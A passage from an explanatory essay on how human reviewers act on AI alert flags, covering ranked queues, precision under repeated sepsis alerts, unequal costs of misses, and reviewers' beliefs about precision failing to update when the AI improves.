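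The students in the chemical plant had five seconds per alarm, but reviewers usually work through a queue, so they can postpone a flag or start with those most likely to be true. Suppose the AI ranks its 900 flags by score, as a finely graded alarm would, and 40 of the top 90 are true. A reviewer who handles only those 90 has a response rate of 10%, equal to the precision, but catches 40 bad items, compared with about 9 for a matcher who picks 90 flags at random.

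The same item may also be flagged repeatedly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a widely used system that repeatedly updates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Precision was 14.5% when the researchers counted each hospital stay once, but about 4% when they counted every prediction, or 24 false alerts for each true one. A clinician who matched at 4% would ignore nearly every alert, but if a patient who was developing sepsis set off 20 alerts, the clinician would have a 56% chance of responding to at least one. The formula of recall times precision holds only when each item gets one flag. With repeated flags, a matcher catches more, though perhaps too late to help.

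In most of these jobs, a miss and a false action are not equally bad, and the imbalance differs between jobs. At 10% precision, the threshold rule favours acting on every flag only if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false action. That is easily true of missing a blood clot in the lungs, but probably not of missing a mispronounced word in an advertisement. Comparing two such jobs at equal precision would test for matching in the same way as changing the payoffs in a laboratory.

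Like operators who ignore an alarm, reviewers who dismiss a fraudulent payment may learn the truth months later or never. They might then judge the AI's precision by their own verdicts, so a reviewer who rejects 95% of flags would come to believe that 5% are true. If the reviewer matched their response rate to that belief, they would keep acting on 5% of flags even if the AI had improved. No experiment described here has tested this, but one could easily do so by improving the AI without telling the reviewers, showing half of them the correct answers, and comparing how often each half acts on the flags.
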